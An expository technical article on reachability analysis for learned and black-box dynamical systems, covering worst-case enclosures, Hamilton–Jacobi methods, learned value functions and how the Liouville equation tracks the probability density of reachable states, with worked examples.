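# Estimating where a learned or black-box system will go, and how likely it is to become unsafe

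## What does a probability add to a set of possible futures?

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory and computer science, computes the states a moving system can get to, given a description of how it moves, the conditions it may start in and the disturbances that may act on it. Its usual purpose is to check safety. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), for example, applies it to a simulated car on a racetrack. The software projects a driving command forward over a limited period and labels it safe if no state the car could get to overlaps an obstacle or a wall.

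Such a check returns yes or no. If a collision is possible, it doesn't show whether one would happen in one run out of three or one in a million. Related work therefore computes how likely each state is, and from that the probability of ending up in an unsafe one. Some of the systems studied are controlled by neural networks, and no short formula describes their behaviour. In *Learning Density Distribution of Reachable States for Autonomous Systems*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict both the future states and their likelihood. They tested it on ten simulated systems, from a two-variable textbook oscillator to an F-16 and a line of eight cars.

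### How a system moves

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines how it will evolve. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough. The ground robot that Meng and colleagues simulate needs four numbers (two for position, one for heading, one for speed), and their F-16 model needs thirteen.

The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes, written dx/dt = f(x), where x is the current state and f(x) is its rate of change. The flow map, Φ(x₀, t), gives the state reached by following that rule from a starting state x₀ for a time t. For example, if a car's state is its position and speed, a car 10 metres along the road at a steady 20 metres per second will be 70 metres along after three seconds, so Φ((10, 20), 3) = (70, 20).

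Meng and colleagues assume that f is locally Lipschitz, which roughly means that nearby states have similar rates of change. This guarantees that every starting state has exactly one future. An unknown constant, such as the mass of a load, doesn't change this, because it can be added to the state as an entry whose rate of change is zero. For disturbances that vary during the run, such as gusts of wind, *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) and *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) give the flow map an extra argument, so that the final state depends on both the starting state and the disturbances.

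Often nobody has f in a usable form. A black-box system is one that people can run or simulate without having its equations. For example, the F-16 model combines thirteen nonlinear equations with layers of control software. Meng and colleagues had no clean expression for the combination, but they could still run the simulator. *LUCID* (2025) uses only a finite set of recorded observations of a system whose controller may itself be a neural network.

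When the simulator is slow, or a calculation needs something the simulator cannot supply, researchers fit a surrogate, a learned model that stands in for the real system or its simulator. The surrogate may predict the whole motion, as the network of Meng and colleagues does, or only the outcome. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a probabilistic model that predicts where a slow simulator will produce failures. In both cases, a probability computed from the surrogate directly describes only the surrogate.

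### Sets, densities and three different questions

Suppose a delivery robot starts somewhere in a loading bay. The reachable set at time t contains every state the robot can be in at that time, over all allowed starts and disturbances. The unsafe set contains the states that count as failure, such as those in which the robot overlaps a shelf. In an aviation example from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), the unsafe states are those in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

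A starting distribution adds probability by assigning likelihoods to the possible starts. The robot may be equally likely to start anywhere in the bay, or it may usually start near the door. The distribution moves and changes shape as the robot moves. The state density ρ(x, t) is the probability per unit volume of state space at state x and time t so, unlike a probability, it can exceed 1. If a robot is equally likely to be anywhere along a half-metre strip, its density there is 2 per metre. *Density-based Stochastic Reachability Computation for Occupancy Prediction in Automated Driving* (2020) uses such a density to predict where a car will be.

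With these pieces in place, "is it safe?" splits into separate questions:

- Can the system be unsafe at time t? It can if the reachable set at time t overlaps the unsafe set.
- How likely is it to be unsafe at time t? Adding up (integrating) the density over the unsafe set gives the answer.
- How likely is it to be unsafe at any time up to T? This depends on whole paths, and the density at a single moment does not settle it.

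The probability that a system is in an unsafe state at a given moment is easily confused with the probability that it enters one at any time during a period. A car may cross a busy junction between the third and fourth second and be clear by the fifth. Its probability of being in the junction at the fifth second is then close to zero, even though it could have hit a lorry while crossing. Satellite research has separate names for the two probabilities. Bernstein (2024), in *Computing the Instantaneous Collision Probability between Satellites using Characteristic Function Inversion*, computes the chance that two satellites overlap at one specified instant, and notes that most of the literature deals with a window of time instead. The wording is looser in robotics, where Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, observe that "probability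 of collision" has more than one interpretation even in basic cases.

One failing run proves that a black-box system can fail. If every run succeeds, the question stays open, and Corso and colleagues point out that proving the absence of failures by sampling could take a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of runs. Sampling is better suited to the more modest goal of estimating the probability of failure.

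### Carrying the risk back to the start

The probability at a single time t rests on a simple identity. Let A be the unsafe set, and let B contain every starting state that flows into A at time t:

B = {x₀ : Φ(x₀, t) is in A}

If no noise acts during the run, then

P(x(t) is in A) = P(x(0) is in B).

The two sides are equal because they describe the same event. Each start has one future, so a run is inside A at time t exactly when it began inside B. In terms of densities, the integral of ρ(x, t) over A equals the integral of the starting density ρ(x, 0) over B. *Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions of the Koopman-von Neumann Equation* (Stengl, Gelß and colleagues, 2023) uses this equality to define the Perron–Frobenius operator, which carries a density forward in time.

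The identity does not hold in this form when the system is noisy. If random gusts push the robot during the run, the same start can lead to a collision in one run but not in another. No set B then separates the dangerous starts from the harmless ones, so one has to average the chance of entering A over all starts.

A small example shows the identity at work. Take a system with a single state variable and dynamics dx/dt = −x², with starts between 0 and 1. One can think of x as the speed of an object under a drag force that grows with the square of speed. Meng and colleagues use this system as a test case because it has an exact solution. The quantity 1/x grows at a constant rate of 1, since its derivative is −(1/x²)(dx/dt) = 1. So 1/x(t) = 1/x₀ + t, which gives

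Φ(x₀, t) = x₀ / (1 + x₀t).

At t = 1, a trajectory that started at 0 is still at 0, one that started at 1 has slowed to 0.5, and the rest lie in between, so the reachable set is [0, 0.5].

Now let "unsafe" mean that x is at least 0.4 at t = 1. The reachable set overlaps the unsafe set between 0.4 and 0.5, so a worst-case check fails. A more precise calculation wouldn't change this, because [0, 0.5] is the exact reachable set, not an overestimate.

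To get the probability, we find B. The condition x₀/(1 + x₀) ≥ 0.4 rearranges to 0.6x₀ ≥ 0.4, or x₀ ≥ 2/3, so only starts in the fastest third of the range become unsafe. If all starts are equally likely, the risk is 1/3.

The share of the reachable set that is unsafe is generally a poor estimate of the probability of becoming unsafe. Here the unsafe part, from 0.4 to 0.5, is one fifth of the reachable set, but the risk is one third, because the motion brings the fast starts closer together than the slow ones.

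Suppose instead that slow starts are more common, with starting density 2(1 − x). The dynamics have not changed, so B is still the interval from 2/3 to 1. The risk is the integral of 2(1 − x) over B, which is (1/3)² = 1/9, a third of its former value. The reachable set is still [0, 0.5], and the worst-case check still fails. The risk fell only because the starting distribution changed, and somebody has to know or assume that distribution. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* treats the distribution as unknown and uses only sampled outcomes.

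The probability also depends on the time the question asks about. Since x only falls, a run is unsafe at some moment up to t = 1 exactly when it starts at 0.4 or above. With uniform starts, the probability of this is 0.6 rather than 1/3.

### What a density offers beyond one number

The identity also lets us estimate the risk without estimating a density. We draw starts at random, run the simulator on each, and compute the fraction of runs that end in A. With 10,000 uniform starts in the example above, this would give 1/3 with a typical error of about half a percentage point. The method works for a black box and takes a few lines of code, so estimating a whole density needs a justification beyond obtaining a single probability.

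A density shows which states are likely. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system whose motion settles into a closed loop. They draw its starting states uniformly from a square, and the density soon concentrates along the loop. States inside the loop remain reachable because runs that begin near the centre take a long time to spiral outwards. A worst-case tool that marks the interior as reachable is therefore largely right, but it doesn't show that most runs are near the loop.

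A density also gives the smallest region that holds, say, 90% of the probability, found by taking the densest places first until they total 90%. For dx/dt = −x² with uniform starts, the density at t = 1 is 1/(1 − x)². This is greatest at the fast end, so the smallest 90% region runs from about 0.09 to 0.5. With the slower starts, it runs from 0 to about 0.41. The two regions are almost equally long but are at opposite ends of the same reachable set.

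In larger systems, the 90% region can be a tiny part of the whole. Meng and colleagues found that, one second into the ground robot's run, about 90% of the probability lay in 3% of the volume of the full reachable set when the starts were bunched closely around one position, heading and speed. When they raised the variance of the starts from 0.02 to 0.1, a region holding 86% of the probability took up 91% of the volume. The 3% figure therefore depends on the starting distribution as well as the robot. All these figures come from the learned network rather than from counting runs.

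The remaining advantage of a learned density is that it can be reused. In the method of Meng and colleagues, the unsafe set and the starting density both enter at the last step, after training, so a user can change either without retraining the network. If someone moves a shelf, for example, the same network can be used with the new unsafe set. Stored runs from plain sampling are reusable too, since one can count them again for a new unsafe set or reweight them for a new starting distribution. But if the new unsafe set is small, or the new distribution favours starts that few stored runs cover, the estimate may depend on a handful of runs or none. A learned density still gives a prediction in these cases, which is useful if it is accurate. *Case Studies for Computing Density of Reachable States* (Meng, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned density in path planning, where the software computes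 the risk of collision while the vehicle is moving.

Researchers commonly judge a predicted density with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a true density p and an estimate q, it is the integral of p ln(p/q), which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If the true density of starts in the example were uniform and an engineer assumed 2(1 − x), the divergence would be 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. Swapping the two densities would give about 0.19, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, which would be the same in both directions.

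KL divergence averages over all states, weighted by their probability, so rare states hardly count. Suppose the true probability of a crash is 1 in 10,000, and an estimate halves it but gets the relative probabilities of all other states right. The divergence is then about 0.00002, which looks excellent even though the estimated crash risk is wrong by a factor of two.

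## How do worst-case methods enclose every state a system can reach?

For dx/dt = −x², a short formula gave the exact reachable set. Most systems have no such formula, so worst-case tools compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the reachable set but is usually larger. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, the system is safe for every allowed start and disturbance. If the two overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach any of the states in the overlap. Much of the work in this field therefore aims to keep over-approximations tight.

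Two main methods apply to a system with known equations. Set propagation takes the whole set of allowed starting states and advances it in small time steps. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe set to find the states from which failure is unavoidable.

### Pushing a set forward

The simplest set to propagate is a box, which has one interval for each state variable. In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x², a starting value x between 0 and 1 changes by about −0.1x² over a short time step of 0.1, so the new state is roughly x − 0.1x². Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately. The first lies in [0, 1] and the second in [0, 0.1], so the difference lies in [−0.1, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.9]. The box is too wide because the calculation treats the two x's as unrelated numbers, as if one could be 0 while the other was 1.

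A Taylor model avoids much of this slack by keeping the polynomial, here x₀ − τx₀² after a time τ, and adding an interval that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how software finds a valid interval. The software guesses an interval, feeds the polynomial plus the guess through the dynamics, and checks whether the resulting error falls inside the guess. If it does, the guess is valid. Otherwise, the software widens it and tries again.

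In the example, suppose we guess that the error lies between −0.005 and 0.015. Feeding this range through the dynamics gives an error between −0.004 and 0.012, which is inside the guessed range. The reachable set at time 0.1 therefore lies within [−0.004, 0.912]. The exact set is [0, 0.909].

### The wrapping effect

Each step starts from the enclosure produced by the last one, so overestimation can build up even when every step is accurate. The clearest case is a rotation. When a frictionless pendulum makes small swings, its position and velocity, suitably scaled, rotate around the origin.

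If an upright square of side 1 is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has side √2, about 1.41. The next 45-degree turn has to start from that whole box, including corners that no real trajectory can occupy, and produces a box of side 2. After eight turns, the true square is back where it started, but the box has side 16 and 256 times the square's area.

Smaller steps make this worse. A turn by an angle θ multiplies the side by cos θ + sin θ, so 360 turns of one degree multiply it by about 480.

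The remedy is a shape that can turn with the motion. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, and contains every point

c + a₁g₁ + … + aₖgₖ, with each aᵢ between −1 and 1.

The square of side 1 has the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Rotating both generators gives exactly the rotated square, with no added area, and any other linear motion can be computed exactly in the same way. For nonlinear motion, a tool can use a linear approximation and add generators to cover its largest error over the set. The list of generators gets longer at every step, so the tool occasionally has to merge some of them, which loosens the enclosure. The approximation error also grows with the size of the set, so a loose enclosure tends to become looser. Splitting the starting set into small pieces and propagating each separately helps, but it requires many more calculations.

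### Enclosing a neural network

A neural-network controller is made of simple layers, so a tool can bound its output by working through them one at a time. In a common design, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Given an interval for each input, the tool computes an interval for the sum and then for the neuron's output. Repeating this through the last layer gives a range guaranteed to contain the controller's command, such as steering or thrust.

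Plain intervals are again loose, because they ignore that different neurons can depend on the same input. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, one neuron outputs x + 1, another outputs x, and the controller subtracts the second from the first. The command is always 1, but intervals give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2]. CROWN, a widely used bounding method, bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of its inputs, so the two x's cancel. Linear bounds also work for a neuron whose sum z may be positive or negative. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, the neuron's output lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2.

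A linear function plus an interval is also the simplest kind of Taylor model. Shen and Chou use this to pass an enclosure back and forth between the controller and the physical dynamics without flattening it into a box each time. At each control instant, their software encloses the command. It then holds the command constant while it pushes the physical state forward to the next instant. A learned dynamics model can go through the same procedure. As with any surrogate, the result then covers only the model, though Shen and Chou note that one can add a bound on its error to the reachable sets. (For small networks there is also an exact method, which divides the inputs into polyhedra on which the network is linear.)

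### What the tools can verify in 2026

Developers of these tools compare them every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for systems with neural-network controllers, covering four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove that a system met its specification. The fourth, immrax, treats the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it solves slightly different problems.

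| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | not verified | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not verified |
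| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not verified | no result | not verified |

The number of state variables does not reliably indicate how hard a problem is. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in about half a minute, but no tool has solved the four-variable docking problem, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. Simulated dockings look safe, but CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grows rapidly over time. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking the starting ranges to a hundredth of their width.

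How a controller is trained can matter as much as the choice of tool. CORA took 412 seconds on the navigation controller trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds on one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. All the networks are small by current standards, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues found the list of solved problems essentially unchanged from 2025.

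Shen and Chou report shorter times on much larger systems. On one graphics processor, their software took 0.20 seconds to enclose two seconds of flight by six coupled quadrotors with a total of 72 state variables. A single quadrotor took 0.14 seconds. The enclosure of the position variables was on average 1.37 times as large as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. But they were testing speed and tightness, and had no difficult specification to prove. The starting uncertainty was also smaller, at 0.05 in position and velocity, compared with 0.4 in the competition's quadrotor problem.

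Enclosures were looser over longer runs. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median enclosure had 1.9 times the sampled volume over the standard period and 18.6 times over a period five times as long. These medians exclude the 42% of runs in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces lowered the longer-period ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

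### Working backwards from failure

Set propagation is a natural choice when the controller is already fixed. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can also settle whether any controller could have avoided the failure, and it finds the best one along the way. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a function l(x) that is positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a typical choice.
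2. For any single run, take the lowest value of l up to the final time T. If it is zero or less, the run failed.
3. Let the control make this lowest value as high as possible, while the disturbance makes it as low as possible. The result is the value function V(x, t).
4. Collect the states where V is zero or negative. From these, the disturbance can force a failure whatever the control does. They form the backward reachable tube.

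A car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs v²/(2a) = 40 metres to stop. If the time horizon is long enough for the car to stop, V is the gap to the wall minus 40. If a slippery road could reduce the braking to 4, the car needs 50 metres. At a gap of 45 metres, V is 5 if the road is certainly dry and −5 if it may be slippery.

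Few systems have such a formula for V, so software solves an equation for it:

min{∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Here H is the largest value of ∇V · f(x, u, d) that the control u can guarantee against the worst disturbance d. It is the rate at which the system's motion changes V. Setting the first entry to zero keeps V constant along a run in which the control and disturbance are both optimal. The second entry prevents V from exceeding l at the current state, since the lowest value of l over the rest of the run can't be higher than its current value. The solver starts with V = l at the final time and works backwards.

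The tube covers failure at any time up to T, so it answers the worst-case version of the third question in the previous section. It also provides a safety filter, which lets an ordinary controller apply any control while V is positive. At the edge of the tube, the filter takes over and applies the control that raises V most.

The difficulty is storing V, because the standard solvers keep its value at every point of a grid. With 101 points per variable, three variables need about a million values, five need about ten billion, and six need about a trillion, which take up about four terabytes at four bytes each. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at about five state variables. Attempts at seven used very coarse grids and quickly accumulated numerical errors.

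Random sampling doesn't remove the exponential growth when the aim is to locate the whole set. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that the number of independent random runs needed to find a reachable set to within a distance r can grow like (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables, T is the duration, and L is a limit on how quickly nearby states can separate.

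### Learning the value function

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs an estimate of V. Training doesn't require precomputed values of V. The software picks random states and times, inserts the network's output and its derivatives into the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the residual, which is the amount by which the equation fails to hold. Training begins at the final time, where V = l, and gradually extends to earlier times.

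Bansal and Tomlin trained neural networks on a problem in which one aircraft tries to hit another. The problem can be described with three state variables in relative coordinates or six in absolute ones. Training took about 16 hours with three variables and 17 with six, whereas a grid would need about a million times as many points for six variables as for three. The three-variable network misclassified 0.43% of the volume. A nine-variable version with three aircraft revealed positions from which a pursuer could force the other two to collide with each other. The usual shortcut of analysing the aircraft in pairs misses these positions.

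DeepReach loses the safety guarantee. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledged that the network will inevitably make errors, which makes theoretical guarantees hard to provide. If the learned value is slightly too high near the edge of the tube, the filter treats a state as safe when the system can't be kept safe from there. This can happen even when average training error is low, since training uses only a finite number of points.

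One response is to prove a bound on the error. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to search the whole region for a point where the trained network's residual exceeds a chosen limit. If the solver finds one, the method trains the network further around it. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the learned V is within a known distance ε of the true one, and the set where the learned V is at most ε must contain the true tube. This restores a worst-case guarantee, but the computation is slow. In a demonstration with two state variables and a network of 16 neurons, the last successful check took 5,537 seconds (about an hour and a half). By comparison, DeepReach's networks had three layers of 512 neurons. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) takes another formal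 approach and reports verified filters for four standard benchmarks.

A check based on sampling takes less computation. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) draws random states from the region that the network marks as safe, simulates each one under the learned controller, and uses the number of failures to bound the unsafe fraction of the region. In a nine-variable problem with three cars, accepting a guarantee that 99.974% of states are safe, instead of 99.999%, allowed the region to grow from 0.56 to 0.81 of the total volume. Because the guarantee is probabilistic, the region may still contain a small pocket of dangerous states.

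*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that errors tend to be on the cautious side. DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although only positive ones push the learned value above the true value. ConDR trains the residual to lie below zero by a margin, and builds the network so that V can never exceed l. A further penalty keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe, which it did when trained without that penalty.

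In the six-variable aircraft problem, DeepReach marked 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, and ConDR marked 0.06%. Givens and colleagues also used both as safety filters for three vehicles with nine state variables. Collisions occurred in 15.5% of runs without a filter, 12.6% with DeepReach and 4.2% with ConDR. Nobody had verified that the starting states were safe, so some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable. The theorem behind ConDR guarantees containment for the exact solution of its modified equation, which a trained network only approximates. Givens and colleagues therefore sampled 200,000 points to bound the networks' error. With 99.9% confidence, the bound holds on 99% of the region.

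### Enclosing every model that fits the data

Without equations, one can still get a worst-case enclosure from recorded data, provided that somebody can bound the noise. Suppose a system has one state variable and follows the rule

next x = a·x + w,

where a is unknown and the noise w never exceeds 0.1 in size. In one recorded step x went from 1 to 0.88, so a must lie between 0.78 and 0.98. In another it went from 2 to 1.66, so a must lie between 0.78 and 0.88. Every value in the second range fits both records, and a safe prediction has to allow for all of them. From x = 1, the next state must therefore lie between 0.68 and 0.98.

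With several state variables, the unknown number becomes a matrix, and the range becomes a matrix zonotope, which has a centre matrix and generator matrices. Multiplying it by a zonotope of current states and adding the noise gives a set that encloses the next states. The data must include motion in every direction, or some entries of the matrix will have no limits. For a nonlinear system, the data alone do not constrain the dynamics between recorded points, so a further assumption is needed, such as a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change there.

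The guarantee holds only if the noise stays within the assumed bound. Bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise has no bound, so it will sometimes exceed any limit the user picks. Suppose the true value of a in the example is 0.8, and an engineer assumes that the noise never exceeds 0.05. The two records then give a range for a of 0.83 to 0.855. This range leaves out the true value, but because it isn't empty, the engineer gets no sign of the mistake. The predicted next state from x = 1 lies between 0.78 and 0.905, while the real system can go as low as 0.7.

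## How does the density of states change as the system moves?

Finding how likely the reachable states are requires tracking how the system's motion moves and deforms the starting density. When no noise acts during the run, the Liouville equation describes this change. It is based on the fact that no runs appear or vanish partway through, so the total probability stays at 1.

### Conservation of probability

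Take a system with one state variable and imagine a very large number of runs, each with its own start. The probability of being in a narrow interval from x to x + h is about ρh. Runs can enter or leave only through the two ends. Probability passes any point at the rate ρf, the density times the velocity, just as the number of cars that pass a bridge each minute is the number per kilometre times their speed in kilometres per minute. The probability inside the interval changes by inflow minus outflow:

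h · ∂ρ/∂t = (ρf at x) − (ρf at x + h).

Dividing by h and letting h go to zero gives ∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρf)/∂x. The textbook *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) uses the same argument.

With several state variables, the interval becomes a small box, and one adds up the net outflow through each pair of opposite faces. The result is the Liouville equation:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρf) = 0.

The conservation of mass in a flowing gas has the same form. In one respect the density problem is easier, as Ehrendorfer notes in *The Liouville Equation in Atmospheric Predictability*. For a gas, one also has to work out the velocity, whereas here the dynamics f supply it at every state. (Random forces during the run add a diffusion term, which turns the equation into the Fokker–Planck equation; *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (2026) treats the Liouville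 equation as its zero-noise case.)

The equation is linear in ρ even when f is nonlinear. *A Quantum Path to Partial Differential Equations* (2026) traces this to the runs not affecting one another, which means their probabilities add. If a robot starts in one loading bay 70% of the time and in another 30% of the time, one can compute the density for each starting bay separately, then add the two with weights 0.7 and 0.3.

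### Following one run

Solving the equation over the whole state space would take a grid, with the same exponential growth that limits Hamilton–Jacobi solvers. Following a single run avoids the grid. By the product rule, ∇·(ρf) = f·∇ρ + (∇·f)ρ, so the Liouville equation becomes

∂ρ/∂t + f·∇ρ = −(∇·f)ρ.

The left-hand side is the rate of change of density for an observer who travels with the run. Its first term is the change at a fixed place, and its second comes from moving to places where the density is different. Along a trajectory, therefore,

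dρ/dt = −(∇·f)ρ.

The divergence ∇·f is the sum ∂f₁/∂x₁ + … + ∂fₙ/∂xₙ. It is positive where the motion spreads nearby states over a larger volume and negative where it squeezes them into a smaller one. The equation works like compound interest at a changing rate, and its solution is

ρ(Φ(x₀, t), t) = ρ(x₀, 0) · G(x₀, t), with G(x₀, t) = exp(−∫ ∇·f ds).

The integral runs from time 0 to t along the trajectory that starts at x₀. For example, if the divergence is a constant −0.5 per second, the density grows by a factor of 1.65 every second. Meng and colleagues call G the density concentration function.

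G depends only on the dynamics and the run itself, so someone who has simulated a run and stored its G can later multiply it by any starting density.

There is a second way to compute G. The Jacobian J of the flow map is the matrix of partial derivatives of the final state with respect to the starting state. The flow turns a tiny box of starts with volume V into a tiny slanted box with volume |det J| · V. The same runs are inside, with the same total probability, so the density must change by the factor

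G = 1/|det J|.

The two formulas agree because the determinant grows at a rate set by the divergence, d(det J)/dt = (∇·f) det J, a result Joseph Liouville published in 1838. The determinant starts at 1, so it equals exp(∫ ∇·f ds), which is 1/G. Ehrendorfer computed G both ways from five starting points in a chaotic three-variable model of the atmosphere, and the curves almost coincided.

In that model, the density along a run rises exponentially in the long term, even though nearby runs of a chaotic system separate. Both can happen because the divergence measures how volume changes, not how distances change. For example, f = (x, −2y) has divergence −1. After one unit of time, a small square of states is 2.72 times as long in x and 0.14 times as wide in y. Its area has fallen to 0.37 of the original, so the density is 2.72 times as high, but the uncertainty in x has grown. A rising density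 therefore does not show that the system will avoid an obstacle in the x direction.

### The example worked out

For dx/dt = −x², the divergence is −2x. It is negative for positive x because fast objects lose speed more quickly than slow ones, which narrows the gaps between them. A run from x₀ is at x₀/(1 + x₀s) at time s, and the integral of 2x₀/(1 + x₀s) from 0 to t is 2 ln(1 + x₀t). Therefore

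G = (1 + x₀t)².

The determinant gives the same answer. With one state variable, it is the derivative of x₀/(1 + x₀t) with respect to x₀, which is 1/(1 + x₀t)².

To express the density in terms of the current state, we solve for the start, x₀ = x/(1 − xt), which makes 1 + x₀t equal to 1/(1 − xt). For uniform starts on [0, 1], the starting density is 1, so

ρ(x, t) = 1/(1 − xt)² for x between 0 and 1/(1 + t), and zero elsewhere.

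At t = 1, the density is 1/(1 − x)², which rises from 1 at x = 0 to 4 at x = 0.5. Its integral is 1/(1 − x), so the probability that the state is between 0.4 and 0.5 is 1/0.5 − 1/0.6 = 2 − 5/3 = 1/3. Tracing the unsafe states back to the starting points above 2/3 gave the same risk.

If slow starts are more common, with starting density 2(1 − x₀), G does not change. The run that ends at 0.4 starts at 2/3 and has G = 25/9, or about 2.78. Its starting density is now 2/3 instead of 1, so the density at 0.4 is 1.85 instead of 2.78.

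*Duality between density function and value function* (Chen and Ames, 2019) turns this calculation into a general method for finding the density at any chosen state. The method runs the dynamics backwards from that state to find where it began, then forwards again while integrating the density. This requires running the dynamics in reverse, which many black-box simulators cannot do. Small numerical errors also grow during the backward run wherever the forward motion squeezes states together, because the backward motion spreads those states apart.

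### When the density stays constant

Density is constant along a trajectory only when the divergence is zero along the run, so that G = 1. A common summary of Liouville's theorem omits this condition, and Meng and colleagues repeat that summary in their introduction as if it held for their systems in general. The error does not affect their results, because the equations later in their paper contain the divergence term and their network trains on those equations. Relying on the summary would give a badly wrong answer in the example above, though. A constant density would be 1 everywhere on [0, 0.5], so half the probability would be missing and the risk would come out as 0.1 instead of 1/3.

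The summary comes from classical mechanics, where it is correct. A Hamiltonian system has positions q and momenta p that follow

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q,

where H is usually the energy. The divergence is ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q, which is zero. A frictionless pendulum is an example. Adding friction that slows the pendulum at a rate c times its velocity makes the divergence −c, and the density then grows as exp(ct). Cars and robots have friction too, and their controllers often squeeze states together on purpose, by steering different starts towards the same target.

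Two of the test systems of Meng and colleagues show the contrast. The Kraichnan–Orszag system, a three-variable model from turbulence research, follows

dx₁/dt = x₁x₃, dx₂/dt = −x₂x₃, dx₃/dt = −x₁² + x₂².

Its divergence is x₃ − x₃ + 0 = 0, so the density along each run stays constant. Its variables do not come in position–momentum pairs, so a system can have zero divergence without having the Hamiltonian form above. The density at a fixed place can still change, as runs with different starting densities pass through it. Ehrendorfer cites the physicist Roger Penrose's comparison with a drop of ink in a tank of water. The ink keeps its volume while it stretches into threads that reach all parts of the tank.

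The Van der Pol oscillator follows

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = μ(1 − x²)y − x,

and has divergence μ(1 − x²). The density along a run falls while x is between −1 and 1 and rises while x is outside that range. In the test of Meng and colleagues, μ was 1 and the square of starts had sides of length 5, so the density was 0.04 throughout the square at first. A run that starts exactly at the centre stays there, with divergence 1 throughout. After 2.5 seconds, the length of their simulations, the density at the centre has therefore fallen to 0.04 · exp(−2.5), or about 0.003.

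On the closed loop where the motion settles, the flow compresses nearby states more than it spreads them. When μ is small, the loop is close to x = 2 cos t, so the average of x² is 2 and the average divergence is −μ. One lap takes about 2π units of time and multiplies the density by exp(2πμ), or 1.9 for μ = 0.1. The density grows without limit because the probability gathers on a curve, which has no area.

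### From weather forecasts to road traffic

Meteorologists were considering the Liouville equation by the 1960s. They know the atmosphere's current state only approximately, and small errors in it can grow until the forecast is useless. In *The Liouville Equation and Its Potential Usefulness*, Ehrendorfer (1994) proposed the equation as a framework for predicting how far a forecast can be trusted.

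In the toy system dx/dt = x − x³, which Ehrendorfer later used, runs settle at 1 or −1, depending on which side of zero they start. Suppose the measured state is 0.05, with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 0.1. A single forecast from the measured value ends at 1, but the density splits into two peaks, and the one at −1 holds 31% of the probability.

Instead of following the whole density, one can follow only its mean and variance. For dx/dt = −x², the mean m changes at the rate −m² − s², where s² is the variance. With uniform starts on [0, 1], the mean therefore falls at a rate of 1/3 at first, while a single run started at the mean falls at 1/4. But the equation for the variance involves the third moment, the equation for the third involves the fourth, and so on, so an approximation is needed to cut off the sequence. Following the whole density avoids this problem, but it is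 difficult for large systems, and a realistic weather model has an enormous number of state variables. *Exploring the limits of ensemble forecasting via solutions of the Liouville equation* solved the equation only for simple geophysical flows, and describes the usual practice in weather and climate work as running a small number of samples.

Spacecraft entry is a more manageable problem because a handful of variables describes a capsule falling through an atmosphere. Halder and Bhattacharya applied the Liouville equation to planetary entry in 2010 and 2011. Hülsmann used it in *Uncertainty Dispersion Analysis* to predict where space debris would land. The predicted landing longitude had a standard deviation of 1.49 degrees, compared with 1.79 degrees in a reference analysis based on random sampling. The nominal landing points differed by 1.3 degrees, which suggests that the two analyses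 used different entry models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the density method's accuracy.

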